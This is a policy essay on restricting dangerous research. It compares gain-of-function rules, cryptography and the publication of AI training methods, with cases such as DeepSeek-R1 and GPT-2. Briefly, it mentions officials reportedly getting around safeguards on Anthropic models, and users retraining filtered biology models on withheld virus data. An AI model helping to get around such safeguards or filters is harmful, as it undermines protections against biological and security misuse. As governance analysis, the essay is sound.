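To work out which projects the order covered, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed those that might qualify and removed those they judged safe. NIH's leadership called this inappropriate and ordered a pause on the full list, according to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them and reported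 that NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis was an odd main target for a rule about pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. But researchers often study how the bacteria resist drugs, and a broad rule about resistance can cover that work. The institute's staff had tried to separate such work from more dangerous research. Their superiors preferred to stop too much for a while rather than miss something, which is reasonable for a short pause but does more harm in a long one.

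The pause grew longer when the White House missed its 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

The U.S. government's policy on high-risk life sciences research bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could significantly harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a change in the species that a pathogen infects, and the return of an extinct pathogen. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on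 dangerous gain-of-function research.

A second class, "potential" gain-of-function research, can still get funding. The researcher and a university committee first analyse the risks and plan changes to keep the experiment out of the forbidden class. A single independent board for the whole government then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The board can also check up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that the rules do not apply to their work.

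The policy regulates publication only lightly. Funders may require a researcher to warn a journal before submitting a paper. Journals "could consider" stricter review, so after 14 years of rule-making the government still relies on editors to act voluntarily.

The policy tells agencies to issue detailed guidance within 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November 2026. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks regulations for researchers, still listed NIH's guidance as pending. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH issues the guidance, so some laboratories have waited about 16 months to learn whether their work is forbidden.

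### The trouble with defining the research

"Gain of function" is a poor legal term. In ordinary biology it means any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes have nothing to do with pandemics. Epstein writes that the ambiguity complicated policy and public debate for a decade.

Officials tried several ways to narrow the restrictions. The simplest was a list of pathogens, which lets a researcher check quickly whether the rule applies. But a list covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Horsepox, for example, was not on the list of 15. The 2013 framework named H5N1, and within months officials had to add H7N9 because people in China were dying of it.

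The 2026 policy drops the list and covers any microorganism or toxin capable of harm. Its seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The remaining limit is the phrase about significant consequences for society, which the policy illustrates with examples such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, or trade losses in farming. A researcher has to predict both what the experiment will produce and what would happen if the product escaped. A project is banned if it poses a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome, and sent for review if such an outcome is merely possible.

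ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, describes the result as a single, clear standard. Lipsitch, who cautiously supported the 2025 order, disagrees and now thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Opponents such as Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, are harsher. She believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

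Gronvall's claim about motive is hard to prove, but the incentives favor caution. A researcher who wrongly declares a project safe risks losing federal funding for five years, while abandoning a harmless project carries no penalty. The American Society for Microbiology argues that this will deprive the country of treatments and warning of outbreaks. Allen Segal, its strategy chief, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training.

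### Private and foreign laboratories

Every American rule since 2012 has worked mainly through federal funding, and the 2026 policy extends this approach further than before. A university that takes federal life-science grants must look for gain-of-function work on its premises that others fund, and report it each year. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and those that don't may find it harder to get grants or contracts later.

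The policy does not bind a company that never wants federal money, and it acknowledges that stopping such work completely would take an act of Congress. For example, the ban on reviving extinct pathogens would not stop a Canadian university from repeating the horsepox project today if Tonix paid for it again.

Foreign laboratories are a similar problem. The United States had funded Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam, so it had some influence. The new policy cuts off funding for life-science research in countries of concern and for work elsewhere that falls short of American safety standards. This keeps American money out of unsafe laboratories but gives up the influence that came with it, and a government that pays for its own research can carry on as before.

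Controls on materials reach some people whom funders cannot. A researcher who wants to build a virus from its sequence usually has to order DNA, and the seller can check both the order and the customer. On 13 November 2026, NIH issued guidance that requires the scientists it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. In October 2027, the requirement will extend to machines that make DNA in the laboratory. The duty again falls on grant holders, but suppliers that want their business will have to screen, and may well apply the same checks to all their customers.

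### Restraint before anyone can do the experiment

Scientists have recently tried to stop one kind of research before it produces anything dangerous. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. In principle, scientists could build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such "mirror life" and that its natural predators might be unable to digest it. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

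Some of the signatories had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, but the goal they gave up was expected to be at least a decade away, while the flu researchers had paused experiments already under way. No company had a product at stake. The signatories also did not seek to restrict the mirror-image molecules that chemists study as possible drugs, though some steps toward those drugs could bring a mirror cell closer.

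The American government adopted part of the proposal in 2026 by listing the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes it will not fund. Huxiu reports that no government has passed a law against the research and that scientists still disagree about whether to ban it.

A few developers of AI models for biology have also left some data out of training. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a DNA model it released with open weights in 2025. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, filtered viruses and toxins from the data for the open version of its ESM3 model in 2024. Both did so voluntarily. A skilled user who has the missing data can still train either model on it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered language models.

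No American rule requires these omissions. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a federally funded researcher proposes to make the agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes.

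## Whether publication of AI methods could be restricted

Officials had the most control over gain-of-function research before an experiment began, when the scientist still needed a grant, a laboratory and supplies. But someone with an idea for training AI more cheaply may need only a few chips and some free time. Six conditions help explain why governments restricted flu research more successfully than cryptography, and most of them are unfavourable to restricting AI methods.

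### Three fields compared

| Condition | Cryptography, 1970s to 1990s | Gain-of-function research | AI training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | A few dozen academics around 1980 | Few (the 2014 pause initially stopped 21 projects) | About 5,000 at the top companies; 70,000 attend the top conferences |
| Dependence on public money | High among academics | High | Low at the leading companies |
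| Physical bottleneck | None beyond a computer | Laboratory, samples, synthetic DNA | Large clusters for tests at scale, but eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied |
| Commercial demand | Weak until the web, then strong | Slight | Enormous |
| Independent rediscovery | About six years for the public-key idea, four for RSA | Two teams at about the same time | About four months for reasoning models |
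| Visibility of a violation | Anyone can see a paper, but not private use | Experiments need staff, premises and orders, though a state could hide them | Anyone can see a paper, but not use inside a company or on a small cluster |

The NSA failed to stop a few dozen academics from publishing cryptography research, though most of them depended on federal grants. The leading AI companies employ roughly a hundred times as many technical staff and pay them with private money. Chips are a more useful bottleneck than anything officials had in cryptography, but limiting access to them makes it harder to test a method in large models more than it makes it harder to invent one.

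A company that sold encryption usually had to reveal its method, because two users need the same cipher and careful customers want experts to examine it. An AI company sells answers, and its customers don't need to know how it produces them. The leading AI companies therefore have a strong motive for secrecy that Stanford's cryptographers lacked, but they keep using their secret methods to stay ahead of competitors.

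Nuclear physics is a more encouraging precedent. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld results that would have sped up work on the atomic bomb. Szilard held back a paper in February 1940, more than two years before the Manhattan Project began. The government could later supply the infrastructure needed to build the bomb, and it demanded secrecy in return. AI companies finance their own data centres, so governments have less to bargain with.

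Restricting publication can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

### Who still publishes training methods

Ten years ago, most leading AI developers were fairly open about their research. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu who regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Many researchers insisted on this because publications built their reputations, so companies that wanted the best people had to allow it.

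Leading American AI companies became more secretive as their models became products. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on papers it considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, which summarises a Financial Times report. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

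Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its Claude models, but not the methods used to train them. Kaplan's disclosures of December 2026 likewise did not explain the methods that had made that year's models so efficient.

Chinese open-weight developers now publish much of what outsiders know about training large models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all released technical reports with their weights. Ideas can spread quickly. The speedrun contest produced the optimizer Muon, and nine months later, by July 2025, Moonshot had used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and published the change that kept the run stable in its technical report.

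Publishing weights and publishing methods are separate decisions. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 but described its training only in outline. A ban on releasing weights would have stopped that release but not a paper on Muon, an optimizer that can help anyone who trains a model.

The Chinese companies have commercial reasons for openness. Webster notes that they compete with OpenAI and Anthropic by offering cheaper models that customers can adapt and run themselves. Bostrom points out that a company can also profit from giving an idea away if it sells something the idea makes more valuable, such as technical support. These reasons could disappear if a Chinese company took the lead or Beijing changed its policy. In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed limiting overseas access to models, including ones the companies had not yet released, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks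 tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Outsiders can't see what a company has withheld, so they can't easily measure how long a withheld method stays unique. Scher suggests that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, everyone else would have to rely on the open-source community, perhaps several months behind the frontier. Most testers put the gap between open and closed models at three to eight months, which is consistent with that. But the gap is an imperfect measure of secrecy, since a rival may be behind because it has fewer chips, or may catch up by using a different method.

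### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's accuracy rose with more training and with more computation spent on each answer. It withheld the algorithm and the training data. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

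DeepSeek offered a preview of its own reasoning model that November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining how to make such a model. The central method is simple. The developer gives a pre-trained model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question, and has it write a group of attempts. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

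advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to write examples of good reasoning, then moves on to new problems.

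DeepSeek reported that this training alone raised its model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics exam from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The finished R1, which was also fine-tuned on some examples, scored about the same as o1 on the exam. The paper also described two more complicated approaches that had not worked for DeepSeek, and knowing about them could save other developers much effort.

Most of the methods needed to reproduce o1 were public before it existed. DeepSeek had published the formula for comparing attempts in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. Competitors lacked confidence that large-scale reinforcement learning would work, and OpenAI's announcement gave them that confidence. Fouchier similarly announced his result before publishing his methods, telling a conference that bird flu could spread between ferrets months before anyone could read how he had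 done it.

OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, R1 was partly a copy, and the 130 days are weaker evidence about independent rediscovery. But OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, and the basic method needs only problems with checkable answers. Moonshot also published a broadly similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model on the same day as DeepSeek, so more than one team was evidently able to work it out.

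Once the method was public, it spread even faster. Within days, a group at Berkeley used a number puzzle to reproduce the effect in a 3-billion-parameter model for about $30 in computing. The puzzle was far easier than the work R1 could do, but the experiment showed that students could study the technique without a large cluster.

Something similar happened in 2026 with hacking. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions, and according to the House committees' evidence, Z.ai needed only about five months to produce one. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Z.ai used the same methods, but a prohibition also has to address equal results from different methods.

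Outsiders caught up quickly in these cases. The typical delay may be longer than four or five months because, as in cryptography, a method that nobody has rediscovered would not appear in the record.

### GPT-2 and the argument over openness

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

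Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the model. The students wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that partial publication was futile. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2 and withheld mainly the weights and data. The students' success is therefore good evidence that it is hard to stop others from producing similar weights once the method is public, but weak evidence about whether withholding a method would work.

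Many of the arguments in the debate over GPT-2 came from computer security, where researchers often publish software flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them. Publishing usually helps defenders there, since a company can write a patch in weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe thought other fields might be quite different. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. Similarly, a published design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour defend against one.

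In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe expected misuse of AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth.

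By their reasoning, publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. For a superintelligence ban, that zone would include a competent group with a small cluster. A government laboratory with hundreds of scientists might well discover the method on its own. Restricting publication would therefore be more effective against small groups than against the secret state projects that worry MIRI most.

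Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable test for setting a rule, but it doesn't ensure that the rest of the field will follow the rule, and under a ban a single publication is enough to spread a method.

Bostrom was more concerned with the race to build superintelligence. If making an AI safe takes six months after the rest of it works, a developer with a long lead could wait, but if everyone has the same algorithms, a less careful competitor could overtake it. The same applies if safety measures make a system slower. Openness about code and science could therefore prevent a developer from pausing when it most needs to.

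But Bostrom also observed that if everyone shares the same algorithms, the main source of advantage becomes access to computing, which governments can control to some extent. This supports an argument for openness within a prohibition. Inspectors who know the best available methods can work out what a cluster of a given size could do, and a secret project can't surprise them with a better method. Plan A, the treaty scheme that would publish new algorithms, relies on much the same idea. Publishing them is sensible as long as dangerous training needs a cluster that inspectors can find, but it would be reckless once such training could be done without one.

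Bostrom suggested that a project might be open while advanced AI was far off and become secretive later. Early openness has smaller drawbacks because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. Choosing when to switch is difficult because nobody can withdraw a paper or a model once it is published.

### Whom each lever would reach

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. A grant condition could forbid work on cheaper training or require review before publication. Such a condition would bind university scientists, who have produced some important methods. Stanford researchers, for instance, developed FlashAttention, which speeds up a central calculation in transformers. Governments could attach the same condition to free time on public supercomputers.

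Grant conditions would not bind the AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends about as much on computing in three months as the National Science Foundation spends on all its work in a year. Grant conditions also would not bind hobbyists like the speedrun contestants, who don't apply for grants.

Rules set by conferences and journals would affect anyone who wants academic credit, including company researchers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, already lets reviewers refer papers for ethical review. It received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. If a security check took four hours per paper, about 45 people working full-time could check them all in a year. Deciding which papers are dangerous would be harder than handling the volume, as the biosecurity board found with two papers.

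A refusal would usually come too late. The transformer paper appeared online in June 2017, six months before its authors presented it at a conference. *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek posted it online. To stop a paper in time, officials would also need to control preprint servers and code-sharing sites. Scher acknowledges that researchers doing high-risk work would have to change their habit of working in public code repositories.

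Governments can apply export law to companies quickly. The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came within days of their release, after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had customers, offices and a commercial interest in settling the matter, which an anonymous author posting a training method would not have.

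American export rules are much weaker against papers because they generally exclude published information. Posting an algorithm on a public website counts as publishing it, and so does sending a manuscript to a journal intending it to be published. If a method were on the control list, a company might need a licence to email it privately to a foreign partner but not to post it publicly. A prohibition would have to narrow this exclusion, which protects open science. That would probably be done by statute and would certainly be challenged in court. In the bird flu case, by contrast, Dutch officials treated submission to *Science* as an export under their own rules.

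AsiaOne reports that China's draft controls of October 2026 also exclude technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. But the registration that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed suggests that officials expect companies to ask them before the first release. It is less clear whether a company would also have to register a paper that describes only a training method.

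A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act would bind people who apply for American patents. In AI this is a small group, because American courts often reject patents on abstract ideas and an open-weight developer has little reason to wait for a patent on something it plans to give away.

A classification law would go further. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* considers a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, in which designated agencies could classify sensitive AI research even if it came from outside government. Publishing classified work would bring penalties similar to those for disclosing other state secrets. The law would apply to individuals as well as companies in the United States, subject to the constitutional limits that the encryption cases left unsettled, but not to laboratories in China. Chinese developers now publish many of the useful methods, so an American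 law alone would mostly restrict people who already publish less.

Companies can try to keep their methods secret without any new law. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law bind their employees, and secure offices and computers make theft harder. But trade-secret law leaves a company free to publish its own methods. It also doesn't stop employees from changing jobs, and California generally won't enforce a contract that forbids them to join a competitor. An engineer who leaves without taking any files may still remember that a certain approach works.

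Scher similarly argues that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge, and doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence, though they may not go through with it. Such a law would deter employees from leaking secrets more than a civil lawsuit does, but it could also deter them from warning anyone about a dangerous project.

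These restrictions would work better together, and best if the United States and China both used them. For publishing restricted methods, universities could lose their grants, companies could lose their export licences, and employees could go to prison. The restrictions would not cover countries that had not joined, and would have little hold over people with their own money and chips. Restrictions in cryptography and biology had similar gaps, but AI has far more people who can work with their own resources.

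### What secrecy hides

Restricting publication could also conceal the progress that a prohibition is meant to stop. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were alarmed by models that outsiders had never seen. More than two dozen sources said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The public learned this from a journalist, and officials would have known no more than the public if they had relied on published papers.

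Companies have reasons to hide unfavorable findings as well as useful methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the Financial Times' finding that DeepMind held back research showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and other work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Neither would have helped anyone train a better model. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they fear the findings could reveal trade secrets. A law that required secrecy would give every company an official excuse to withhold such findings.

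Outside researchers also notice things that developers miss. Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a weak model fails its tests while an unsafe one may seem fine for a long time. If so, independent researchers are most useful on safety, and cutting them off from current methods would particularly harm safety work.

Supporters of restriction can reply that regulators and safety researchers could read a paper without it being public. A developer could submit its methods to an authority in confidence, as in the review before publication that Scher describes. Bostrom distinguishes openness about a project's plans and capabilities from openness about its code. The first lets society prepare and doesn't require the second. He considers openness about safety techniques plainly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else.

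*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes separating evidence that a safety claim is true from details that would increase a model's capabilities. It sets four levels of disclosure, starting with full public release. The strictest requirements apply only to claims that will inform decisions about deployment or governance. Companies could use this approach to show evaluators how a model behaved without explaining how they trained it.

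Supervised disclosure could give the authority better information for setting a compute cap than journals do. The authority could require the side-by-side test that Davidson describes, run with as much compute as the cap allows, and then adjust the cap without publishing the method. But after o1, competitors learned a great deal from the news that a method worked, so the authority might publish only an average gain over many methods and several months.

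The authority would need staff who understood what they were reading. Even the NSA's experts missed the importance of Rivest's grant proposal, although test results would be easier to judge than a proposal. The authority would also need to be independent, because a government that wanted its own companies to win might encourage a dangerous advance it learned about, and foreign governments would expect it to. MIRI's plan to share everything with both the United States and China would reassure each about the other, but it would also give both countries every new method.

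A central archive of the best unpublished methods would be a very valuable target for spies. The authority could reduce the risk by inspecting methods at the developer's own offices and keeping only test results and a record that the inspection took place. Outside safety researchers could work there too, under confidentiality rules that protected their right to report a danger. These measures would not reach a developer who never came forward, and if the research itself were banned, coming forward might mean confessing to a crime. The law would therefore need to protect people who promptly report a forbidden discovery, much as MIRI's draft offers a secure channel to a scientist who makes one by accident.
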